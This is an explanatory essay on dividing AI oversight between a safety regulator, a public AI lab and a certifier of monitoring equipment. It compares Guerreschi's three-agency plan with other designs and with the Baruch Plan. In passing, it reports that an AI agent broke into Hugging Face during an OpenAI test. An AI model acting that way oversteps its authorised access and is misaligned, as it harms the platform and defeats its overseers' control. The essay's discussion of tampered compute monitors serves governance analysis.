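# Separate agencies for AI governance: a safety regulator, a public AI lab and a security certifier

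## Three jobs in overseeing AI: making rules, building systems, certifying equipment

A government that wants to control the risks of advanced artificial intelligence has to decide which body does which job. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Private companies build most of these models, and someone has to write and enforce safety rules for those companies. Some proposals add a public lab that would build frontier systems for governments. Where oversight depends on equipment, such as a monitor in a data centre or an encrypted line between two capitals, someone has to certify that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with it.

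These jobs do not require any particular number of agencies. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed eight functions that international bodies might perform, including developing frontier AI, setting safety standards and monitoring compliance, and noted that organisations could divide them in several ways. In their own grouping, one body sets standards and possibly monitors compliance, while another builds AI systems. Their list has no separate entry for certifying oversight equipment, which is the least familiar of the three jobs and takes the longest to explain.

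### What each job produces

A regulator makes rules and issues orders that bind other people. An AI regulator would set safety rules for developers, check whether they comply, and order corrections or a halt. It would need a statute granting it these powers, a right to see what companies are doing, and penalties large enough to deter violations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, licenses and inspects nuclear power plants and can order one to shut down, but it runs none itself. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) describes the July 2026 version of an American bill that would create a similar role for AI. A new official in the Commerce Department would write the rules, receive reports of serious incidents (such as theft of a model or loss of control over one), and license outside inspectors.

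An agency can test AI systems without having the power to regulate them. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models but cannot order anyone to change one. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have had similarly limited powers under a House draft bill. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June 2026 that the draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year to evaluate AI systems and write voluntary guidelines.

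A public lab develops advanced AI for public purposes and is owned or controlled by one or more governments. It needs money, computing hardware and scarce staff, but no authority over anybody else. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual comparison, since its member states pay jointly for machines that few of them could afford alone. The comparison is a loose one. Ho and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for joint research on AI safety, but for an organisation that would hold a dangerous technology they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's bank of nuclear fuel.

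Public labs also vary considerably. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* proposes a consortium of many states and private AI companies, which would share control and dividends. Both count as public labs here, although a rival government would presumably view them very differently.

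A certifier tests equipment or software against a published standard and issues a certificate stating that it conforms. UL, for example, is a company that tests household appliances for safety, and its mark is common on appliances such as toasters in the United States. A certifier needs access to designs and samples, competent testers and, most of all, people's trust. It has no power to give orders, so a certificate changes behaviour only when a buyer, an insurer or a regulator insists on seeing one.

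The word "certify" causes some confusion in AI policy because it can apply to the AI developer or to the instruments used to monitor the developer. Several American bills would rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government approves to check whether a developer meets safety requirements. Ho and colleagues also treat issuing certificates as part of monitoring compliance. In the three-agency proposals, the certifier approves only the monitoring instruments, and others take the readings and decide how to respond.

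### Equipment that both sides have to believe

Governance-support systems are the equipment and software that oversight relies on. They include secure channels for diplomats, monitors that record how much computing a data centre does, and the control subsystems of AI models, which determine, for example, who can access a model or update its software.

An example shows why someone might want a separate body to certify equipment. Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A training run, the long computation that produces a model, takes place in a data centre on thousands of specialised processors, or AI chips. If one chip performs 10^15 operations a second, then 100,000 chips perform 10^20 and reach the limit after 10^6 seconds, a little under twelve days. A satellite photograph would show the building and perhaps its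 power supply, but not whether the chips had spent that time on forbidden training or on answering customers' questions.

Each state wants a device inside the other's data centres that measures the computing and sends back the readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines verification as checking whether a claim is true. Here, each state claims that it stayed under the computing limit.

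A worries that B has altered the device in B's data centre. If the device misses half the operations, B can train at twice the agreed limit while the readings show it within the limit. B worries that A designed the device to copy B's models or to stop B's chips in a crisis. A wants the device sealed against B, whereas B wants to take it apart. The same fears apply in A's data centres, with the roles reversed. The agreement works only if both states believe both sets of readings.

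Inspecting the box once is not enough, because the fault might lie in a component that neither state made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines a more ambitious arrangement, a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors would re-run part of a computation to check that it matches what the other side declared. Both states would need confidence that none of the many companies in the chip supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a hidden weakness. Processors with openly published designs exist, but they are far slower than the best AI chips. Reaching mutual confidence might take years of joint work, though several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with chips that nobody fully trusts. A device that only counts operations is simpler than a whole data centre, so it should be easier to trust, but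 it presents the same kind of problem.

State B would not trust a device certified by state A's national regulator, because that regulator answers to A, and A would have the same objection to B's regulator. An international regulator might avoid this problem, but it would have a conflict of interest in a dispute. If it used the device's readings to accuse a state of breaking the agreement, the state would reply that the device was faulty, and the regulator would have to judge a complaint against its own certificate. Upholding the complaint would also cast doubt on every earlier finding that relied on the same model of device.

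An AI lab has better technical qualifications, since its engineers know the chips and how someone might fool a monitor. But the lab is itself subject to the limit, the device sits in its own buildings, and a generous reading allows it a bigger training run. Joint ownership by A and B would remove the national bias but not the lab's interest in generous readings. If the lab also certified devices in its competitors' data centres, it would have a reason to be stricter there than in its own.

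The argument for a certifier is that a body that only issues certificates gains nothing from a high or low reading, and the discovery of a fault would damage the credibility of its certificates, which are all it has to offer. A and B might still distrust it because of where its testers and money come from.

*Trustless Computing Certification Body*, by the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, the organisation behind the three-agency plan, claims that rival alliances do not have equal confidence in the control systems of frontier models, even when those systems use military-grade technology. This is an advocate's judgement, not a measurement, but the case of A and B shows how it could be true. The document also says that heads of state and ministers lack compatible devices secure enough for sensitive conversations, so they mostly have to meet in person.

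### Keeping conflicting jobs apart

Letting the lab vouch for the device is one case of a general problem, which administrators address through separation of functions. This means giving tasks with conflicting aims to different bodies with different heads and budgets. A single agency might both build a frontier model and decide whether it is safe to release. Suppose its director has promised ministers a working system by June, and in May the agency's own inspectors report a fault that will take four months to fix. The director has to choose between keeping the promise and acting on the report, and the inspectors know that the director controls their budget. With separate bodies, the lab's director still wants to meet the deadline but doesn't decide whether the fault should delay the release.

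This conflict becomes a dual mandate when a statute requires one body both to promote an activity and to regulate it. The House draft of June 2026 came close to creating one in the Commerce Department, where CAISI would have tested AI systems and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have helped promote American AI standards abroad. Because CAISI's guidelines were voluntary, this was not strictly a dual mandate. It would come closer if Congress gave the department power to block models and kept the promotional work there.

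Capture is a separate problem, in which a regulator drifts toward serving the companies it regulates. It can happen without bribery or any change in the law. The regulator depends on the companies for technical information, and its staff may hope to work for them one day. The companies also attend every hearing, while public attention comes and goes. A regulator can be captured even if safety is its only legal purpose, and a dual mandate does not, at least in principle, prevent a regulator from being strict.

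Separating the agencies removes a dual mandate by definition, but it does less to prevent capture, because an independent regulator still works with the industry every day. If a public lab belongs to the same government as the regulator, the pressure to be lenient comes from colleagues and ministers as well as lobbyists.

The bodies' independence from one another matters as much as their number. Separation is weakest when the bodies are units within one agency. Each unit has its own staff and perhaps its own procedures, but the head of the agency can usually reassign people or move money. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed National Cyber and AI Investigations Board that would work roughly like this. The board would be part of CISA, the US agency for cyber defence, and would investigate the causes of major cyber incidents but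 have no power to regulate. It could therefore have to investigate an attack that CISA had failed to prevent. The bill provides some protection, including published criteria for choosing cases and regular oversight by Congress.

A stronger arrangement puts several agencies under one board. Each agency's head can refuse requests from the others, but the board appoints the heads, settles their disputes and can sacrifice one agency's purpose to another's. The three-agency plan seems to fit this arrangement, since the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative describes the lab and the certifier as agencies of one new intergovernmental organisation. The certifier would also help create the secure devices it certifies, so it would have its own conflict of interest from the start.

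The strongest arrangement gives each body its own founding law and budget, so that only a legislature, or the parties to a treaty, can merge them or change their purpose. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports a framework close to this, in which a new federal authority would be funded by the fees AI companies pay for their charters. Fees free a regulator from the yearly fight over appropriations, but they also make it financially dependent on the companies it oversees, which is awkward for a body meant to resist capture.

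### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In March 2026 the White House was still telling Congress not to create any new federal body to write rules for AI (IAPP, *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step supervision, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's internal tests (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In September six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on safety audits with President Trump (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). By 4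 December Congress had three competing proposals for a new regulator (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three would place it inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, but AP found no consensus yet on what a final law should contain.

### Three positions and five questions

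Some advocates want the regulator, the public lab and the certifier to be separate agencies. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group of NGOs, promotes a global version of this arrangement. Others want a single authority that both builds advanced AI and regulates it, modeled on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. A third group wants private development overseen by a strong public regulator, with no public lab.

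They part on five questions:

- Does a body that promotes a technology regulate it badly, or do other pressures explain the failures that people blame on dual mandates?
- Can a regulator judge frontier systems competently if it does not build any?
- Would a public lab reduce the danger from private competition, or would it be one more competitor?
- Could rival states trust certified oversight equipment enough to stake an agreement on its readings?
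- Would three bodies catch one another's mistakes, or would each assume that another was handling the problem?

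## The case for three separate agencies

The plan for three agencies comes mainly from Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and former technology executive who founded the Trustless Computing Association, a non-profit in Geneva. From 2015 the association promoted only the certifier, which it wanted states to create for secure communications. It held conferences and met officials from more than 15 states to win support. It added the regulator and the public lab in 2023. This history probably explains why the plan has a certifier when most others do not. It is also a reason for some caution, because the association had spun off a company to build products that would meet the certifier's standards, according to its *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* (2024), a fact sheet written partly for donors.

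### The 2023 proposal

In June of that year Guerreschi (2023), in *Harnessing AI Risk*, proposed three intergovernmental organisations, which are bodies that states create by treaty.

The public lab would aim for "decisive and sustainable global supremacy" in AI that people can control. Member states would give it all their advanced AI systems, including military ones, along with the intellectual property and the researchers. They would make it a crime for their citizens to work on dangerous AI projects abroad, and might conscript experts. The lab would pay its staff twice the market rate. Guerreschi suggested putting the lab in a neutral country, or on a nuclear-powered ship that moved from port to port, to reassure states that no host government controlled it.

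The regulator would be an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, and would enforce a ban on dangerous AI outside the public lab. It would coordinate intelligence and police agencies, which would watch AI researchers and large data centres much as they already watch people who might build weapons of mass destruction. States or companies that broke the ban would face embargoes or, in extreme cases, joint military strikes. The real IAEA has far less power, since it can inspect nuclear sites and report violations but cannot use force.

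The certifier would set standards for secure communications and for the control subsystems of AI models. It would also build the first products to meet those standards, starting with simple mobile devices for diplomats, heads of state, scientists and journalists. Guerreschi thought this would cost less than 100 million Swiss francs and take less than two years. While still working on the stricter technical standards, the certifier would write a first set of rules requiring AI and social media companies to verify their users' identities and offer a paid service as an alternative to advertising. For a time, then, it would build, certify and regulate, even though the plan is based on separating those jobs.

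Guerreschi justified having three bodies in only one sentence. He accepted that they "could be a single IGO" (intergovernmental organisation), but preferred three under a common governance framework because the separation of powers would provide some checks and balances.

The 2023 version had a more serious gap. The regulator's ban applied only outside the lab, so the division of roles did not itself give the regulator authority over the most powerful AI in the world. The lab would have to limit itself to "human-controllable" AI, which Guerreschi defined as AI with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction or a severe catastrophe over the next 100 years, or a similarly tiny figure that states would agree on later. Nobody has a reliable way to measure such a probability, so in practice the limit would depend heavily on who made the estimate. Guerreschi didn't give that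 task to any of the three bodies. If the lab made the estimate, it would be judging its own compliance.

### One organisation with three agencies

By 2024 the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, Guerreschi's campaign for the plan, had renamed all three bodies and changed the relationship between them:

- The AI Safety Agency would set global safety standards and enforce a ban on dangerous AI.
- The Global Public Benefit AI Lab would be a joint venture of states and technology companies.
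- The IT Security Agency would develop and certify governance-support systems.

The three bodies were now agencies of one organisation, which made them less independent. But the ban now covered dangerous AI "worldwide", with no stated exception for the lab, so the regulator could, at least on paper, tell the lab to stop.

The Initiative also scaled back its goal for the lab from supremacy in AI to "leadership or co-leadership". Companies that joined could keep developing and selling their own AI within safety limits, whereas the 2023 lab would have had a near-monopoly on advanced systems. This makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it makes the regulator's job much harder, because it would have many advanced developers to watch.

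The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI"* also proposes that the parent organisation define acceptable risk. One of its first tasks would be to write a measurable definition of "safe AGI" and keep it up to date. This is better than leaving the definition to the lab, but the member states that vote on it would also receive the lab's dividends, so they would have some reason to prefer a loose one.

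The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative also leaves the separation incomplete, because its plan for the lab lists compliance certificates among the things the lab would sell. A lab that certifies its competitors' compliance has the conflict of interest that a separate certifier is supposed to remove.

### An assembly to write the treaty

Guerreschi cares at least as much about how states would write the treaty as about which agencies it would create. The Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union refused it. Guerreschi (2024) argued in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* that a constituent assembly, where delegates write a founding charter, could avoid a similar failure.

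The Trustless Computing Association's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024) calls on a group of diverse states to draft and ratify a treaty by following the process that produced the American constitution. A few states would meet and agree on rules for electing an assembly. The assembly would draft the treaty by majority vote, so no single state could veto the text. The treaty would take effect once enough states had ratified it, as the constitution did after nine of the thirteen American states had done so.

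Votes in the assembly would depend mainly on population and GDP. Citizens would elect 20 percent of the delegates directly, and a random draw would choose another 5 percent. As poorer countries gained literacy and internet access, the influence of GDP would fall to zero.

As a rough illustration, suppose that a state's voting weight is the average of its shares of world population and world GDP. The US, with about 4 percent of the people and 25 percent of the GDP, would have a weight of about 14.5 percent. India, with about 18 percent of the people and 4 percent of the GDP, would have about 11 percent. Once GDP no longer counted, the US would fall to about 4 percent and India would rise to about 18. On these assumptions, the US would be agreeing in advance to lose almost three-quarters of its voting weight.

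The Initiative makes some concessions to powerful states. Its submission to the Future of Life Institute offers "AI superpowers" substantially more voting weight. If either the US or China joined, its participation would be suspended until the other joined, so neither would have to bind itself alone. The first seven states to join would also get temporary economic and voting privileges, although the 2023 proposal had promised membership on equal terms.

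Majority voting in the assembly would stop a country from blocking the treaty's text, but that country could still ignore the treaty. The American constitution likewise bound only the states that ratified it. Rhode Island held out until 1790, but the union could manage without it because it was small and surrounded by members. An AI treaty without the US or China would leave out a country where much of the dangerous development might take place.

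### Conflicting aims and the lab's finances

Four main arguments support dividing the work. Guerreschi makes three of them. The fourth, about conflicting aims, is the general argument for separating functions, and the lab's financial plan shows how it would apply here.

The lab would need at least $15 billion at the start, mostly from project finance, which repays investors and lenders from the project's own income. States and companies would also sign contracts for the lab's products before the products existed, so the lab would have both investors and customers waiting for results.

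Suppose the lab finishes a model and its safety staff estimate that the risk is three times the permitted level. Fixing the model would take a year, during which the lab would earn less than it had promised its investors. The director can accept the delay or ask whether the estimate was too pessimistic. A limit of one in a million is so hard to measure that some assumption could always reasonably be changed to give a lower figure, so the safety standard can slip even if the director is honest.

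A separate regulator would have no investors to repay and no product to deliver, so it could estimate the risk with only safety in mind. The argument is strongest when the risk is uncertain, because whoever makes the estimate then has the most discretion. It is weaker if the same member states fund the regulator and share the lab's profits, because they can then pass the financial pressure on to the regulator.

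### Checks on power

The second argument, which Guerreschi makes himself, is about how the new bodies might misuse their power. His regulator could direct surveillance across many countries and call for military action. His lab, if it succeeded, would have the most capable AI in the world. A single director in charge of both could use the ban to shut down every rival while the lab continued without limits. Guerreschi warns in the 2023 text that the new organisations could become "a sort of global dictatorship or oligarchy".

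If the lab and the regulator were separate, no single agency would both have its own advanced AI and be able to ban other people's. To abuse both powers, the heads of the two agencies would have to cooperate, and either could expose the other.

This depends on what stands above the agencies, and all of Guerreschi's versions put them under a shared framework. He seems to trust the constituent assembly more than the division into three agencies. He considers the quality of the process by which states create the organisations the key safeguard, because mistakes in their founding rules may be impossible to correct later. He also wants new assemblies every ten years or so to fix those rules. So a supporter of the plan could accept a single agency with a good enough charter, and having three would add little under a bad one.

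### Benefits in exchange for restraint

A ban on dangerous AI requires states to give something up. A regulator can offer them safety in return, but a state gets much of that safety whether it joins or not, because preventing a catastrophe protects everyone. Each state would therefore prefer the others to accept the restrictions while it carried on as before.

The lab is meant to solve this problem by giving members a share of its technology and profits, which outsiders would not get. Guerreschi takes the idea from the IAEA, whose non-nuclear members accepted limits on weapons in exchange for a promise of help with civilian nuclear energy.

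We can write the choice as a simple inequality. Let *B* be the total value of the lab's benefits and *s* the share that a state receives. Let *d* be the extra safety the state gains because it joined, and *V* the value of the AI programme it would have to give up. If the state considers nothing else, it should join when

*sB* + *d* > *V*.

For a state with no advanced AI industry, *V* is close to zero, and so is *d*, because the state's decision hardly changes the global risk. Whether it joins therefore depends on its share of the lab. This is why the Trustless Computing Association expected smaller states to join and build the lab before the US and China did. The privileges for early members raise *s*.

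For the US or China, *V* is enormous, and a share of an international lab is unlikely to match it. But *d* is also large, since a treaty can do much more to prevent a catastrophe if both countries join. They would therefore have to join mainly for safety, and the lab is most attractive to the states whose restraint would do the least to prevent a catastrophe.

The lab also risks a circular problem, because it has to be good enough to attract members but needs their money and talent to become good. If the superpowers and their companies stay out, *B* may be too small to attract anyone.

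Even if the exchange works, it supports having a public lab and a regulator but doesn't show that they should be separate. The IAEA both promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. A single AI authority could likewise offer benefits and enforce restrictions.

### Trust between rivals

Only the last argument requires a certifier. Rival states need monitoring equipment that both sides trust, and neither would accept a device that the other had certified alone.

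Guerreschi adds that states need trusted equipment before monitoring begins, because they must first negotiate the treaty. He thinks leaders cannot do this properly while intelligence agencies can break into their phones. He cites Liechtenstein's ambassador to the UN, who said the pandemic delayed a UN initiative on the use of the veto by two years. Guerreschi infers from this that diplomats could not negotiate well enough online. That is plausible, but unreliable or inconvenient video calls could have caused the delay just as easily as insecure ones.

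If he is right, the certifier should come first. It could also exist without the other two bodies, since two governments might want a secure line between them even if they never agreed on a lab or a ban. A fairly small project could show whether their engineers could trust the same device. If the certifier failed at this stage, it would at least fail before any treaty depended on it.

### Other ways to divide the work

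Several other designs also separate rule-making from building AI, which suggests that the idea does not depend on Guerreschi's plan. But none of them has a separate body to certify oversight equipment.

Ho and colleagues grouped their eight functions into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what is known about the risks and opportunities. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop advanced AI or distribute access to it, and an AI Safety Project would give researchers the computing power and models they need for safety work. This splits the public lab's job between a body that would spread AI's benefits and one that would study how to make AI safe. A state could support the safety project without paying for a competitor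 to the leading companies.

Belfield (2025) also proposed four institutions in *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation*. National regulators would supervise developers, and an International AI Agency would check that the national systems were adequate. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without an approved system could not import advanced chips. The US and its allies would build frontier models in a joint project with private companies.

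Belfield's regulator and lab are more separate than Guerreschi's, because an international agency would oversee the rules while an alliance owned the lab. The drawback is that China would have no share in the lab and might see it as a threat. Belfield also relies on a different incentive. States would accept regulation to keep their supply of chips, so the plan wouldn't need the lab to reward them. That incentive works only while a few friendly countries control the supply. "Certify" could mislead here too, because the international agency would certify a country's regulatory system, not the monitors in its data centres.

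*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, takes a more gradual approach. A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on general aims and leave detailed commitments to later agreements, called protocols. States agreed on the UN's climate convention in 1992, for example, and later added the Kyoto Protocol. With a framework convention on AI, states could start without deciding how many agencies they want. But they might never agree on a protocol with any force, which would leave a regulator without the power to restrain anybody.

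*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues (2024), is the closest to Guerreschi's plan. It proposes first preventing the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for 20 years, and then building an international system with three main bodies. An International AI Safety Commission would set and enforce the rules. The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would pool the members' expertise. An International AI Tribunal would settle disputes.

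Guerreschi proposes no separate court, although his criticism of older arms treaties suggests his plan needs one. He complained that the US and Russia had left several treaties after accusing each other of violations, with no outside body to rule on who was right. His certifier might show that a monitor's readings were accurate, but two states could accept the readings and still disagree about whether the activity broke the treaty.

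The similarity between the two plans is only weak evidence that separate groups reached the same answer. Guerreschi's funding request, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, lists Tolga Bilge, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, as a volunteer who worked 60 hours for the Coalition.

| Design | Regulator | Public lab | Certifier of oversight equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harnessing AI Risk Initiative | AI Safety Agency | Global Public Benefit AI Lab | IT Security Agency |
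| Ho and colleagues | Advanced AI Governance Organisation, mainly for standards | Frontier AI Collaborative; AI Safety Project for safety research | No separate body |
| Belfield | National regulators, which an International AI Agency checks | Joint project of the US and its allies | No separate body |
| CIGI framework convention | Left to later protocols | Left to later protocols | Left to later protocols |
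| *A Narrow Path* | International AI Safety Commission, with a separate tribunal | GUARD, mainly for research | No separate body |

The three-agency plan depends on three claims: states should build a public AI lab, rule-making and building belong in different bodies, and certifying equipment should have its own agency. Someone could agree with most of the sources in this table on the second claim and still reject Guerreschi's certifier. They could also accept the need for certified equipment but give the work to an existing standards organisation.

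### From many states to two leaders

In July 2024, Guerreschi announced in *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* that the campaign would run mainly through a new coalition of NGOs. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI (CBPAI) launched that December. Its early funding request still listed all three agencies, but the budget for the lab had grown from $15 billion to "several hundred billion dollars".

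The campaign has fallen far short of its targets. In September 2024 the Trustless Computing Association hoped to sign up three to seven states by December and at least 15 to 30 by November 2025. It had some reason for optimism, since representatives of four African and South American states had met its staff in Geneva, a large regional organisation had written to express interest, and three of the top five AI labs had held preliminary talks. But on its funding page in December 2026, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI reports ten NGO members and names no state that has joined.

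Its first summit kept moving as well. The organisers planned it for June 2024, then for November, and then for spring 2025.

Lack of money may explain part of this. The association wanted $1.5 million over three years, and said that $80,000 would cover its essential work in 2024. In December 2026 the Coalition put its total funding to date at $70,000, including $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker that supports work on threats to humanity's future. Guerreschi had also reported in mid-2026 that the fund would give another $45,000. The Coalition was spending about $7,500 a month and had one full-time director. An organisation of that size could hardly run a diplomatic campaign in dozens of capitals, so its failure to recruit states is weak evidence that they would reject the plan from a better-funded sponsor. But no government has yet tested the central claim that a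 share in the lab would persuade states to join.

Around the end of 2025 the Coalition changed its strategy "from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion". It now wants Presidents Trump and Xi to lead a treaty together. Xi has already called for global AI governance, so the Coalition concentrates on about a dozen people who might influence Trump. Its staff toured the US in October 2025 and held a first round table in Washington in September 2026. The Coalition claims "working channels" to four of its twelve targets, though these are far from commitments.

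In January 2025, *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) argued that the world could not rely on the US and China to define the treaty. About a year later, Guerreschi reversed that position, writing that "it is all in the hands of two men". Neither the later essay nor the Coalition's latest funding page mentions the three agencies. Both describe a long strategic memo on how to win over Trump's circle, and the Coalition says the memo also covers ways to enforce a treaty.

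A treaty led by two superpowers would also change the case for each agency. The lab was supposed to attract states that could not build advanced AI themselves, but the US and China already can, and a joint lab would require each to share its best technology with its main rival. They would still need monitors that both could trust, so the argument for a certifier is at least as strong. Checks on power would be more necessary, since little could restrain two governments that jointly controlled the regulator. Guerreschi's own objection from January 2025, that other states may refuse to obey strict bans they had no part in writing, still applies.

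## The case for one authority that both builds and regulates

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI takes its name from a 1946 United States proposal for a single international authority that would run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry and police everybody else. The reasoning came from a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and its board of consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company called the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its most prominent scientist. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, contains most of the arguments that people now make for a single AI authority.

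### The trouble with inspectors

The consultants first considered the obvious scheme, in which states would promise not to build atomic bombs and an international agency would send inspectors to check, and unanimously concluded that it would fail.

Inspection was difficult partly because peaceful and military work look much the same. A reactor that produces heat for a power station can also produce plutonium for a bomb, so an inspector has to work out what the owner intends. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working.

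The inspectors would also know too little to catch new ways of cheating. They could not look for a technique they had never heard of, and an operator who discovered one would keep it secret. The consultants therefore thought that the controlling agency had to do its own research and development to know as much as the operators.

People with that much knowledge would not want to spend their careers checking other people's accounts. Inspection would give them "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". The consultants feared that the job would attract the kind of men who had joined the Prohibition squads. An agency that also built things could recruit as the young airlines had, by offering people a part in a growing industry.

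Even good inspectors would not end the rivalry between states. Each state would suspect the others of cheating, and so would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

### Owning the mines and the reactors

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. States and companies could do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors. The consultants expected that about half of all atomic power might be open to competition in this way. They deliberately gave the Authority a "dual purpose", to promote atomic energy and to maintain security.

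A monopoly makes cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to prove that it has a military purpose, as they would if states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes.

A monopoly would make inspectors' accusations more reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 legal national sites and ten of them secretly divert material. Inspectors catch nine of the ten, but they also wrongly suspect 5 percent of the 990 honest sites, or about 50. Only nine of their roughly 59 accusations are correct, so every accused state can plausibly claim innocence. Under a monopoly, there are no honest national sites to accuse by mistake, so almost every national site that inspectors find is a real violation, although they still have to find the hidden ones.

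An authority that builds its own plants can also make them easy to check. It might leave a uranium deposit in the ground because its output would be hard to audit, or choose an enrichment method because it is easier to control. Its scientists could visit a licensed reactor as fellow researchers and inspect it at the same time.

All this relied on the fact that nobody can make an atomic bomb without uranium. The consultants admitted that control would be much harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

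They gave much less thought to who would oversee the Authority. It would answer to the United Nations and to individual states, but they left the details for others to work out "with extraordinary care and ingenuity". They warned against giving the Authority unnecessary functions, and wanted universities and companies to keep doing most kinds of research.

### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet refusal

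President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the United Nations. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the single authority and wanted it to be "the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge". His main change was to have the treaty fix penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The original report had relied on openness and cooperation to enforce the rules, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American weapons laboratory. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the penalties. He warned that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

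The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before serious negotiations began, while the United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as international controls took effect. Neither side moved in the six months after Baruch's speech. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme, recounts that the Soviet Union was unwilling to surrender its veto and abstained when the proposal came to a vote on 31 December 1946. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

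In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) examined the disputes over ownership, stages and the veto, which bear on the single authority in quite different ways.

The dispute over ownership came directly from the decision to have one authority both build and regulate. An authority that runs all the dangerous work has to control mines and factories inside its member states, and The Spectator (1946) recognised within days of the speech that every state would have to surrender sovereign rights to it. An inspectorate would have needed intrusive access, but not ownership.

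The veto was also a design question, but it had little to do with combining building and regulating in one authority. Baruch could have demanded penalties that no country could veto for an agency that only inspected, or he could have dropped that demand and kept the Authority. TIME's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the clause "unrealistic".

The argument about stages came mostly from distrust. The Americans would lose their advantage if they destroyed their bombs before they knew whether the controls worked, and the Soviet Union would give up its own programme while its rival was still armed if it accepted the controls first. No arrangement of agencies would have removed that problem. It is also unclear whether either government still wanted a deal. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic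 Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that the American administration had also given up hope by the middle of 1946. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

The episode is very weak evidence about whether a single authority would have done its job well, because nobody set one up. It is better evidence that rival states will refuse to create one. They eventually accepted the much weaker IAEA in 1957. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the blogger Signore Galilei concludes that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

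### One builder for advanced AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the best-known AI version, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 operations. The 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier example of states A and B would reach that limit in under three hours.

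The case for giving MAGIC, a proposed consortium, a monopoly is mainly about timing. Many proposals rely on testing a model after a company has built it, but a model might become dangerous during training, so overseers would need to be present throughout and able to stop the run. MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models that were only as capable as existing ones. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more powerful models, and if it could not prove them safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023), which also promotes MAGIC, adds that world leaders and AI experts would decide when innovation was safe, and describes this as democratic oversight.

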